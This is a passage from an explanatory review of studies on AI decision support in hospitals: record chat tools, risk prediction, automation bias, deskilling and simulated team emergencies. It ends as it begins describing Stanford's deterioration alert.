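Duke did measure time, in the strongest trial of record chat described here. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, recruited 20 doctors, nurses and other staff across seven specialties. Each person completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a patient's case for a cancer meeting, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record, in random order. The typical task took 9.7 minutes with the ordinary record and 6.0 with Scout, including typing the request and waiting for the answer. If ChatEHR's users saved the same 3.6 minutes per question, they would save a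 total of 18 hours a day rather than 50.

Senior doctors rated the quality of the finished work out of ten without knowing which tool each person had used. Work done with Scout scored 0.8 points higher for completeness and about the same for accuracy and relevance.

Perceived workload on the NASA-TLX fell from 32.8 to 24.1 out of 100. Most of the drop came from mental demand and effort, which fell by 17 and 18 points. Frustration did not change significantly, and participants thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout, although the graders disagreed. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have found themselves. With Scout, people mostly verify answers and may feel less responsible for them.

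Duke built the tool it was testing in the trial, and the doctor who wrote each specialty's tasks also graded them. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew the patients, so the result applies better to a doctor covering an unfamiliar ward at night than to a nurse on her third day with the same patient, who has less to look up. Only three of the 20 participants were trainees, so the trial cannot show whether juniors gained more.

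Gao and colleagues also told participants to check Scout's output. Doctors on a busy ward may check less. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, piloted AI drafts of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that, across 100 general medical admissions, residents edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by doctors. Attendings then rated the AI drafts as more complete but found more inaccuracies in them.

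The combination of light editing and more errors suggests that the residents trusted the drafts too much, whereas light editing alone could have meant that the drafts were good. William Small, the study's lead author, blames automation bias. NYU Langone has since added a link from every fact in a summary to the note it came from. The attendings were a second check, but they can catch errors only if they know the patient or read the notes. If they rely on the same draft as the resident, they are likely to miss the same facts, as in the joint-miss calculation.

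### Predictions and recommendations

A summary leaves the decision to the clinician. Other tools go further and estimate a risk or recommend an action. For these tools, the evidence on workload differs from the evidence on decisions.

AICare predicts risk from a patient's test results over many visits. It plots the estimated risk over time, ranks the results that matter most and adds a short recommendation from a language model. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested it with 16 clinicians in three Chinese hospital departments. Staff in two kidney departments estimated dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year, and obstetricians estimated the risk of early birth for women expecting twins or more. Each clinician assessed five cases with AICare and five with a static summary of the same data, and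 filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each set.

| Measure | Group | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt workload (0–100) | 9 seniors | 44.4 | 38.4 |
| | 7 juniors | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 9 seniors | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| | 7 juniors | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Seconds per case | 9 seniors | 114 | 132 |
| | 3 juniors | 111 | 75 |
| Correct assessments | 5 seniors | 56% | 80% |
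| | 3 juniors | 73% | 60% |

Felt workload fell significantly for the group as a whole. The average fall was about the same for juniors (5.8 points) and seniors (6.0), so the table doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' description of the relief as particularly pronounced among juniors. They based that description on the fall being statistically significant only for juniors. The seniors' changes varied more from person to person, which made their average fall less certain.

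The groups did use the tool differently. Seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as juniors and switched more often between past and current data. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors spent their extra time testing the model's logic, while juniors used its output to structure their own analysis. One junior doctor said he looked at the overall curve first to judge the patient's risk. A chief physician lost trust when the tool's recommendation flagged a digestive disease that the patient's data showed was absent.

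The figures on time, accuracy and use of the screen cover only three juniors, all from the same regional hospital. The study's list of participants includes only one person there with five years' experience or less. The other two juniors were probably nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience, so the differences between juniors and seniors may partly be differences between nurses and doctors.

The accuracy figures also rest on few judgments. With three people judging five cases each, the juniors' fall from 73% to 60% is a drop from 11 correct answers out of 15 to nine. None of the differences in time or accuracy was statistically significant, but confidence rose significantly across the 16 clinicians. Higher confidence without higher accuracy would be worrying, but the study is too small to show whether accuracy improved.

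A survey of mental health staff likewise suggests that relief from workload is not limited to junior staff. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026) asked 131 clinicians in English talking-therapy services to compare two kinds of recent assessment, one in which an AI chatbot had already questioned the patient and written a report, and one in which the clinician had only the usual referral. Clinicians at all levels of experience reported a lower mental load with the report, and the difference was larger for those who did more assessments a week. However, they rated their work from memory, and researchers from the company that sells the chatbot took part in the study.

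Lighter work does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 doctors and advanced practice providers watched 12 short simulations of badly injured children and had about two minutes for each to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In three cases they had no AI. In another three, a display gathered the vital signs and examination findings as a voice reported them. In the remaining six, the display also gave recommendations once the voice had finished. The researchers scripted the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

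Without AI, participants made the right decision about 56% of the time. With the gathered information alone, the odds of a right decision were 1.26 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the true effect could be a moderate harm or a large benefit. When recommendations were added, the odds were 1.80 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Neither display slowed participants down.

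The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that recommendations work and summaries don't. The recommendations also came too late to explain the whole gain. In 103 of 306 decisions that had a correct recommendation, the participant had moved on before it appeared, and only 15 answers changed from wrong to right after it appeared. Until the recommendation appeared, both displays held the same kind of content. Yet final answers given at that stage were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was due to follow, compared with 55% with information alone. Some of that gap arises because people who later corrected a wrong answer no longer counted in the early group, and some could be chance.

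Wrong recommendations did little damage. In 71 decisions, participants saw a wrong recommendation before finishing, and in two of these they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations altogether. These were experienced or specialist trainees who knew that the system could make mistakes, which probably made them more careful than a tired doctor whose software was right about the last 50 patients.

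A British study of antibiotics also found that clinicians could ignore bad advice, but its results for good advice were less encouraging. Moving patients from a drip to tablets can shorten their stay and prevent infections from the drip. According to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, 19% of patients in England stay on a drip even though they meet the criteria for switching. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, from the research network CAMO-Net, describes a randomised experiment in which 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals decided about written cases with and without AI advice on switching.

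In most cases, the AI made little difference to the decision. It had a significant effect when it advised against switching, which made clinicians more likely to leave the patient on the drip. In interviews, participants described a culture of caution, and the AI may have given them a reason to be cautious. If hospitals adopted such a tool to get patients off drips sooner, it could have little effect or delay some switches. Whether that would be bad for patients depends on how often the cautious advice is right.

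The AI could explain its advice, but participants opened the explanations in only 9% of the cases that offered them. Doctors may also rarely open NYU Langone's links to source notes, which give them a quick way to check but not the time or a reason to do so.

### Do juniors gain most?

Junior clinicians have more to gain from software that supplies patterns they have not yet learned, but they may also be worse at noticing when it is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Expertise was the most common factor, appearing in 34 studies. In the review's count of how AI changed the performance of experts and non-experts, non-experts gained more in six studies, experts gained more in two, and the groups gained about equally in nine.

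So juniors gained most in about a third of these 17 studies. This kind of count is limited because a small study can find equal gains only because it has too few people to detect a difference. The studies are also a poor match for ward work, since 29 of the 45 used images or video, only two took place in real clinical settings and only three used language models.

A simple model shows why the answer varies. Suppose a clinician makes yes-or-no decisions and is right in a share *a* of cases, while the AI is right in a share *b*. When the two agree, the AI changes nothing. When they disagree, the clinician follows the AI in a share *f* of cases, regardless of which of them is right. Following the AI then fixes some of the clinician's mistakes and spoils some correct decisions. The clinician's accuracy changes by:

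gain = f × (b − a)

If an AI is right 85% of the time, a junior who is right 65% of the time and follows it in half of disagreements gains 10 percentage points in accuracy. A consultant who is right 80% of the time and follows it in a fifth of disagreements gains one point. If the AI is right only 60% of the time for the patients on a particular ward, the junior loses 2.5 points and the consultant loses four. Juniors gain most when the AI is much better than they are and they are willing to follow it, but the same willingness lowers their accuracy when the AI is worse than they are.

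The review suggests that experts tend to follow AI less, though not consistently. In four of five studies, experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. In five of ten studies, they followed its advice less often, while the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. The ability to reject wrong advice is the most useful kind of expertise here, because it contradicts the assumption that people follow good and bad advice equally often.

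### Better than the clinician, worse than the model

According to the formula, someone who follows the AI indiscriminately will have an accuracy between their own and the AI's. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, show that this happens in practice. They reanalysed 8,723 reads, each a single clinician judging a single case, from earlier studies of chest X-rays and melanoma. The studies had recorded clinicians' judgments with and without AI, as well as the model's own predictions.

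Clinicians and models gave a probability that the patient had the disease. Khosravi and Huo scored each judgment as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 if the disease was present and 0 if not. A judgment of 70% scores 0.91 if the patient has the disease and 0.51 if not. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of the gap between the clinicians' and the model's scores that AI support closed.

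| Setting | Reads | Gain over clinician alone | Shortfall from model alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 24% |
| X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 14% |
| X-ray, design 3, no patient history | 875 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 43% |
| X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | 0.084 | 0.021 | 80% |
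| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | 0.071 | 0.033 | 68% |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone. In the two X-ray settings with patient history, the gain over unaided clinicians was too small to rule out chance. Some clinicians judged the same case more than once, so their memory of it may have affected the comparison.

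AICare's results fall in the same order. At the regional hospital, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time without it and 72.5% with it, while the model alone was right on eight of the ten cases (80%). Jackson and colleagues likewise cite a trial in which a chatbot outscored doctors on a test of diagnostic reasoning, but doctors with access to it did no better than doctors without it.

Clinicians who use AI advice can be more accurate than they or the AI would be alone if they accept good advice more often than bad. Suppose the consultant is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 85%, with only the AI right in 15% and only the consultant right in 10%. If the consultant accepts 70% of the good corrections and 20% of the bad ones, accuracy rises by 0.70 × 15 − 0.20 × 10 = 8.5 percentage points, to 88.5%.

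Explanations don't reliably help people tell good AI advice from bad. In Jackson and colleagues' review, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In the melanoma data, clinicians did slightly worse with explanations than with AI support alone. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound reasonable, whereas a link to the original note lets the reader check whether the fact is there.

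These results don't mean that hospitals should let the models decide alone. In a chest X-ray study, each image has a known answer and the model only has to estimate a probability. On the ward, clinicians also have to notice when a patient looks worse than her results suggest, ask what she wants and decide what to do next. One resident who tried AICare pointed out that it could not detect swelling or subtle changes in a patient's mental state. But for tasks that require only a single judgment from recorded data, the results undermine the common assumption that a clinician with AI must be the best option.

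### Losing skill, or never gaining it

Clinicians' own accuracy may change after they start using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopy (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They measured the doctors' own skill by looking only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

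These were experienced doctors, so the worry about skill is not limited to juniors. But the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. Critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose sharply after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and patients in the two periods may have differed. The fall is a reason to run a randomized trial, but the study doesn't settle whether AI caused it.

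A clinician's accuracy with AI is (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*, where *a* is the clinician's own accuracy. If *f* is a half and regular use lowers *a* by six points, accuracy falls by three points with the tool and by six when the software is down. A trial that tests clinicians only in their first week would miss both losses and overstate the long-term gain.

Juniors may never build the skill in the first place. Zhu and colleagues worry that juniors will treat AICare's output as a finished conclusion and stop practising the analysis themselves. They also suggest that the tool could support learning if it made juniors work through the evidence. Their study lasted about an hour, which is too short to show which would happen. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some trainees to use the tool for several months and then testing all the trainees without it.

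### What a single user's scores leave out

Most of the experiments took place in conditions unlike those on a hospital ward. AICare's participants worked through cases one at a time in a quiet office, whereas trainee doctors on wards switch between patients' charts all day. A summary might help more on a ward, because doctors have to find their place again after each interruption, or it might help less, because they lack time to check it. Experiments that present one case at a time do not test either possibility.

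Experiments with individual clinicians can also measure the wrong thing. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for judging tools by whether clinicians trust the AI, accept its advice and do well at the AI's own task. These measures can miss cases where a doctor follows only part of a recommendation, or where a wrong recommendation leads the doctor to order another test that finds something useful. Clinicians also use AI explanations to justify decisions to colleagues or communicate with patients, which an experiment with one person at a screen would not capture. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest simulating conversations within the care team as one way to measure such benefits.

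Studies of individual clinicians also miss any extra work for colleagues. At NYU Langone, residents did less editing, but attendings found more errors. A study that timed only the residents would count the lighter editing as a gain and ignore any time the attendings spent on corrections. The same applies to verification in AICare. If seniors take longer because they test the model's reasoning, and they also have to test the reasoning behind their juniors' AI-assisted plans, the juniors may save time by adding to the seniors' work.

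If an intern uses record chat to ask about an old heart scan instead of asking the registrar, measures of the intern's time, accuracy and NASA-TLX workload will show the time saved, but not what the intern and registrar would have learned from talking.

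## Experiments with whole teams in simulated emergencies

Hospitals train staff for emergencies on mannequins that have a pulse, breathe and can be made to deteriorate. Researchers can use the same training rooms to test software on a whole team, because they can give every team the same crisis and film what people say to each other. The experiments so far are few and small, but they can show whether a tool leads colleagues to talk to each other more or less, which tests of one clinician cannot.

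### A diagnostic display in the operating room

Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025), in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, staged a malignant hyperthermia crisis at a German teaching hospital. Malignant hyperthermia is a rare reaction to common anaesthetic gases in people with a particular genetic defect. Exhaled carbon dioxide rises suddenly, the heart races, the muscles may stiffen, and the patient's life can be in danger within minutes. Staff have to turn off the gas, keep the patient asleep with a different drug, increase the oxygen and give dantrolene, which treats the reaction. The early signs fit many other problems, so a reliable diagnosis also needs a blood gas test, which measures oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity in blood from an artery.

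Fourteen teams of one anaesthetist and one anaesthetic nurse took part. The researchers randomly gave seven of the teams a touchscreen called Cassandra. The patient started to deteriorate two minutes into the scenario, which ended when the team ordered dantrolene. Teams could question two actors playing the surgeons and phone a senior doctor. At that hospital, one senior covers two or three operating rooms.

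Cassandra's screen stood in front of the drape between the surgeons and the anaesthetic team, where the doctor and the nurse could both see it. One of them typed or spoke a suspected diagnosis, and the screen showed it with six alternatives in order of probability. Each diagnosis had a row of boxes for its symptoms, with the most important first. A green box meant the symptom was present and a grey one that it was absent. A blue box marked a symptom the system could not detect, such as sweating, so the team had to look for it. Most hospital tools share only what is already in the record, but the blue boxes prompted the team to gather new information.

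A researcher in the control room next door, not a learned model, updated the boxes on the screen by hand to match the mannequin's state, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The experiment therefore shows only how teams behave when the display is correct.

Without the display, the anaesthetist did most of the diagnosing alone. Some pairs talked a lot and others hardly at all, and nurses tended to give an opinion only when the doctor asked. In one team, the anaesthetist asked the nurse two questions about the blood gas results and got a late answer to one of them. The anaesthetist then read out the remaining results as statements.

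With the display, the doctor and nurse usually went through the symptoms aloud, in the order on the screen. They pointed at the boxes as they spoke, so each could see which symptom the other was thinking about. When one anaesthetist was busy preparing an infusion, the nurse entered the diagnosis and began reading out its symptoms. In another team, the anaesthetist was still considering sepsis, so the nurse counted the green boxes for each diagnosis out loud until they agreed to treat for malignant hyperthermia. All seven teams with the display ordered a blood gas test, while many teams without it settled on the diagnosis before ordering one.

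The anaesthetist still led every team. Wolf and colleagues describe the change as nurses gaining a say in the diagnosis without challenging the doctor's role.

| Measure | With display | Without display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 545 seconds | 519 seconds | Not significant |
| Spread of times (standard deviation) | 173 seconds | 284 seconds | Not significant |
| Nurses' felt workload | 7.71 | 10.74 | Significant |
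| Doctors' felt workload | 9.86 | 11.45 | Not significant |

The workload figures are NASA-TLX averages, apparently on the questionnaire's 20-point scale rather than the 100-point one.

The two average times are close, but an experiment with seven teams in each group is too small to rule out that the display slows teams down. The averages and spreads in the table imply a 95% confidence interval from about four minutes faster with the display to five minutes slower. Either difference would matter greatly in a crisis that can kill within minutes.

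Nurses with the display reported less frustration and effort. Wolf and colleagues think part of the reason is that when an anaesthetist phoned the senior, the nurse heard only half the conversation and had to guess the rest while staying ready for the next task. The study shows that the display relieved nurses, but not that it relieved them more than doctors. Workload fell by 3.0 points for nurses and 1.6 for doctors, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

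The display also had a drawback. Teams without it often acted on a hunch and turned off the anaesthetic gas very quickly. Teams with the display did this later because they were concentrating on getting the diagnosis right, and meanwhile the gas causing the reaction kept flowing. This delay was a disadvantage whatever the diagnosis, because a team loses little by switching to another anaesthetic while it makes up its mind, even if its hunch turns out to be wrong. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such a display should list harmless first steps next to the symptoms.

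### Calling the senior later

Anaesthetists without the display usually phoned the senior doctor while they were still considering diagnoses. Most teams with the display consulted the screen at that point instead. When they phoned, they stated the diagnosis and asked for more staff to prepare the drugs.

There is a good case that this is an improvement. In five of the six teams that Wolf and colleagues describe working without the display, the call did not affect the decision. The anaesthetist had already made it and spent the call listing the evidence. A senior responsible for three rooms would probably prefer one short, definite request. The nurse also took part in the discussion at the screen but could not join the phone call. On this view, the display replaced a conversation that was mostly a formality and left the senior free to attend to other patients.

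But there are other reasons to call. An early call lets the senior and any extra staff arrive sooner, and the senior might have told the slower teams to turn off the gas. The figure of five in six comes from a case where the anaesthetist's first idea was right, and a second opinion is worth most when the first idea is wrong. It is also based on only six calls. If one of them changed the decision, the true share of calls that do so could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. In the simulation the senior could only talk by phone, whereas a real one could have come into the room and noticed something.

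The favourable reading is more convincing about the content of the calls, and the unfavourable one about their timing. A hospital could separate timing from content by requiring teams to call for help as soon as a patient deteriorates, whatever the screen shows, and to work through the diagnosis while help is on its way. The researchers timed the start of the deterioration, the start of the life-threatening phase and the order for dantrolene. A repeat of the experiment should also time the phone call and when the team turns off the gas.

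Accurate software may make a call to the senior seem less necessary, but bad advice can make it seem more necessary. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI and could change the doses. The researchers had written all the recommendations and made a third of them unsafe, with extreme doses.

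Before seeing any advice, doctors wanted a senior's help or a second opinion in 40% of cases. This rose significantly to 57% after unsafe advice, and was 36% after safe advice, which is not significantly different from 40%. If only one recommendation in 20 were unsafe, the overall figure would be 37%, so a mostly reliable tool might slightly reduce calls to seniors. However, the doctors were only answering a question and did not have to call anyone.

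Junior doctors, defined here as those with less than five years in intensive care, wanted help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. Juniors blocked 79% of the unsafe recommendations themselves, and seniors blocked 83%. If cases where the doctor asked for help are also counted, the figures rise to 94% and 91%. Juniors therefore depended more than seniors on being able to ask someone, and a tool that led them to delay asking would weaken that safeguard.

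### What good teams did after consulting a machine

In an earlier simulation, Bienefeld and colleagues compared how better and worse teams used a machine that every team had, so there was no comparison group without the technology. They divided 180 Swiss intensive care doctors and nurses into 45 teams of four. Each team treated one of three simulated patients: one with a heart attack and a disturbed heart rhythm, one with several injuries and a collapsed lung, and one in septic shock.

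The "AI agent" was a ventilator that continually adjusts its breaths to the patient. All participants had worked with it for at least six months. It does not suggest diagnoses, so participants consulted it by opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns in the patient's breathing. In one example, a team member disputed a colleague's diagnosis of fluid pressing on the heart because the ventilator showed very shallow breaths and one lung sounded wrong.

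An observer sorted 9,850 events from the videos into five kinds: asking a colleague for information, consulting the ventilator, using other equipment, proposing an explanation for the patient's condition, and voicing doubt about what someone was saying or doing. The researchers then used lag sequential analysis, which tests whether one kind of event directly follows another more often than it would by chance.

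Suppose 1,000 events include 200 consultations of the ventilator and 100 new explanations. If the order were random, a new explanation would directly follow about 20 of the consultations. If it actually follows 32, the excess is 12. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 3.8, so the z-value is 12/3.8, or about 3.2. A z-value above 1.96 means the sequence is more common than chance would explain, and one below −1.96 means it is rarer.

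| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the ventilator, then proposed an explanation | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulted the ventilator, then voiced doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then proposed an explanation | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asked a colleague, then voiced doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The two groups did each of the five things about equally often, but the better teams were more likely to say something useful right after looking at the ventilator.

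The evidence is stronger for voicing doubt than for new explanations. Two independent z-values have to differ by about 2.8 before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is 4.2 for voicing doubt but only 1.5 for new explanations. Even the larger gap needs some caution, because the analysis pools the events from all the teams in a group, and a few talkative teams could account for much of it.

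The analysis covers only the next event, and a person who asks one question often asks another. The negative values for asking a colleague therefore do not mean that colleagues stifle ideas.

Two intensive care doctors scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist of about 30 items. Bienefeld and colleagues then split the teams at the median score, with 22 above it and 23 below. Because performance defined the groups, the comparison cannot show that a behaviour caused good performance. Looking at the ventilator may have prompted doubts that led to better treatment. But the same results would also appear if experienced teams both treated patients better and understood the ventilator's curves well enough to argue from them.

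A median split also treats two teams with nearly equal scores as opposites if the median falls between them. Since each of the three scenarios had its own checklist, a difficult scenario could have put its teams in the lower group. Finally, every team had the ventilator, so the study cannot show whether people speak up more with such a machine than without one. Bienefeld and colleagues say that a randomised trial would be needed to establish cause.

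Speaking up also helps the patient only if it changes an unsafe decision. In Festor and colleagues' experiment, the researcher playing the nurse made three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept their original decision. The other two, both juniors, switched from blocking the unsafe dose to allowing it, and none switched the other way. If doctors accepted these recommendations as often as they accepted unsafe advice overall, about six of them accepted a dangerous dose and did not change their minds despite the nurse's attempts.

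The nurse's script covered the technology's benefits and limits and the legal position, while the nurse who counted Cassandra's green boxes was talking about the patient and had something to point to. One anecdote and one scripted actor are too little evidence for a comparison, but researchers could test the effect of the screen by having an actor raise the same correct objection with and without one to point at.

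### Shared screens and private ones

A chatbot on a laptop seems to have had the opposite effect to Cassandra. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) randomised eight teams of final-year students in Finland (41 people) to work through 18 trauma scenarios with or without ChatGPT-4o mini. Students with the chatbot could ask it anything and had no training in using it.

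Teams with the chatbot talked less. Students turned to the laptop or silently read its answers, and often accepted them without much discussion. The session leader rated each team's collaboration from 1 to 5, giving all four teams without the chatbot a 5 and the four teams with it 3, 3, 4 and 5. With so few teams, this difference was not quite statistically significant. The session leader knew which teams had the laptop and used an unvalidated scale.

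The chatbot did not make up for the lost discussion. Teams without it answered correctly in 67 of 72 cases and teams with it in 60 of 72, a difference that again fell just short of significance. All four teams without the chatbot knew when a patient with a chest drain needs surgery to open the chest, but none of the teams with it did. Average response times were about the same, probably because teams with the chatbot spent time reading instead of talking. Students without the chatbot also gained more confidence.

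The wrong answers are weak evidence about current software, because ChatGPT-4o mini was a small, free model, far weaker than today's, and the students questioned it in Finnish, which probably made its answers worse. A better model would fix the errors, but teams might still fall silent, since people have to stop talking to type a question and read the reply.

The layout of the tools may explain why the two experiments had different results. Cassandra showed a list that both people could see and had to fill in together, while the laptop gave answers to whoever was reading it. But Cassandra's users were qualified staff working in pairs on a single case, and the students worked in groups of four to six on a series of cases, so layout is only one possible explanation.

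Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, tested a system that combines shared and private displays. Eighteen teams in Calgary and Geneva treated a simulated child in cardiac arrest. Each team had a leader, a medication nurse and a documenting nurse, and three actors filled the other roles. Nine teams used the standard pocket card, and the other nine used the system. In the teams with the system, the documenting nurse entered each step on a tablet, and a large wall screen showed everyone the current and next tasks. The leader and the medication nurse also wore headsets that displayed instructions for their own roles.

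The system follows a fixed resuscitation guideline, so it is closer to a rule-based alert than to AI. Teams with the system scored 39.2 out of 54 on TEAM, a standard scale for rating emergency teams from video, and the others scored 35.8, a significant difference. Ratings of leadership were almost identical. The raters could see which teams had the headsets. Teams with the system had also talked through a practice case while the others reviewed the card for the same amount of time, and the practice may have helped their coordination.

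Perceived workload, out of 100, fell by 15.0 points for the leader, 13.7 for the documenting nurse and 12.8 for the medication nurse. The first two reductions were statistically significant but the third was not, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the system does not affect medication nurses' workload. Because the three reductions are so similar, it is safer to conclude that everyone probably benefited a little and that the trial was too small to confirm this for the medication nurse.

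*Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* (Siebert, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results of the same trial. Teams with the system gave the first dose of adrenaline after 97 seconds on average and teams with the card after 114, but the difference was not significant. The guideline calls for later doses every three to five minutes, and 2 of 19 fell outside that window with the system, compared with 9 of 21 with the card. Cassandra's results were similar, with no clear gain in speed but less variation between teams. Electric shocks, however, strayed further from their two-minute schedule with the system, by 47 seconds on average compared with 26 with the card, although this could be chance.

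The system also gave the documenting nurse a new kind of responsibility. All its prompts depend on what the nurse enters, so a missed entry could mislead the leader, the medication nurse and everyone reading the wall screen at once, whereas a missed entry on paper leaves a gap in the record.

Who holds the tool also matters. In *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*, Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) gave 12 teams of American residents or medical students a tool that estimates the risk from bleeding in the stomach or gullet, sometimes with a chatbot that answers questions about the guidelines. They gave the tool to the most senior member, to imitate a normal hierarchy, while the juniors examined the mannequin and looked up test results. Several juniors said they had barely seen the tool. One had left it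 to the senior and concentrated on the patient's history and examination.

This arrangement keeps the juniors' observations independent of the software, which protects against everyone missing the same thing, but it also keeps the tool from the people who could learn the most from it. Nine students but only two residents called it very helpful or a source of expertise. Some students compared it to a consultant or an attending, and one followed its suggestions even against their own judgment. Residents were more likely to see it as a partner, and half of those who led a team said that it had not affected their decisions. The study was too small for significance tests, but it suggests that some members of a team can defer to the same software that others treat as an assistant.

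### Scoring a team that includes software

Teamwork rating scales give higher scores to teams that share information, coordinate and support each other. If the documenting nurse misses an entry and the wall screen then prompts a dose too early, a team that calls out the dose, confirms it and gives it promptly could score higher on TEAM than a team that stops to argue about it.

Shaikh and Eppich criticise TEAM, along with ANTS for anaesthetists and OTAS for surgical teams, for missing how staff deal with an AI. These scales are still useful, since poor communication harms a team with or without software. But a higher score with a tool does not show that the team is using the tool well.

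Festor and colleagues' method could fill part of the gap. Because they knew which recommendations were unsafe, they could count both the unsafe ones that doctors let through and the safe ones that doctors stopped. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. Researchers could test whole teams this way by making a display like Cassandra wrong in some scenarios and recording who notices, whether that person says so and whether the team changes course.

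Shaikh and Eppich also want simulated AI to match the real systems in how slowly it responds, how it expresses uncertainty and how it fails. They recommend telling teams beforehand what the software can and cannot do, and discussing with them afterwards how they used it. That would be good training, but in an experiment a thorough briefing may make participants more careful than staff on a real ward, so researchers should vary the briefing as well.

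### Small samples, single cases and prototypes

The experiments are too small to settle whether tools make teams faster. Given how much diagnosis times varied between Wolf and colleagues' teams, an experiment with seven teams using the display and seven without it would reliably detect only a difference of about six minutes or more. Detecting a one-minute difference would take about 240 teams in each group, far more than a single hospital could recruit. Researchers would need fewer teams if each one handled several crises, some with the display and some without, because they could then compare each team's times with its own. Each crisis would have to be different, since a team that has just treated malignant hyperthermia will think of it sooner the next time.

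Using several crises would also address a second weakness. Wolf and colleagues tested one rare condition, malignant hyperthermia, and Cheng and colleagues tested one cause of cardiac arrest. Malignant hyperthermia suits a display that lists symptoms, because its early signs are ambiguous and a test can help to settle the diagnosis. A display might add nothing when the diagnosis is obvious. When the true diagnosis is missing from the list, the team could spend time comparing seven wrong ones.

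Most of the tools were prototypes or stand-ins that were new to the teams. The exceptions were the ventilator, which the Swiss staff already worked with, and the Finnish students' chatbot, which was free for anyone to use. Teams used Cassandra once, for about ten minutes. After a few months of use, they might turn off the gas first and check the boxes afterwards, or skip the boxes. A real product would also have to detect symptoms without help from a researcher next door, so some of its boxes would be wrong or out of date.

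Unlike most hospital staff, the anaesthetist and the nurse in the simulated emergencies also stood side by side with one patient and one screen, and had nothing else to do. A patient with pneumonia on a general ward may get worse over several hours while her nurse looks after three other people and her doctor is on another floor. The nurse and doctor then cannot point at the same box on a screen, and a tool meant to bring them together must first get the attention of both.

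## Ward studies of AI warnings that a patient is getting worse

After a warning reaches both the nurse and the doctor, they still have to agree on what to do. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* distinguishes identifying a deteriorating patient from responding, and notes that most research has been on identification. Stanford Hospital in California designed its warning programme around the response. Other hospitals have tested similar predictions but differed in who received them and in the rules for what happened next.

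### Stanford's alert and huddle

The programme uses the deterioration model that Epic sells with its record system. Every 15 minutes, the model combines the latest values of 31 measures, such as vital signs and laboratory results, into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk of transfer to intensive care, a call to the rapid response team (specialists who come to the bedside in an emergency), cardiac arrest or death.

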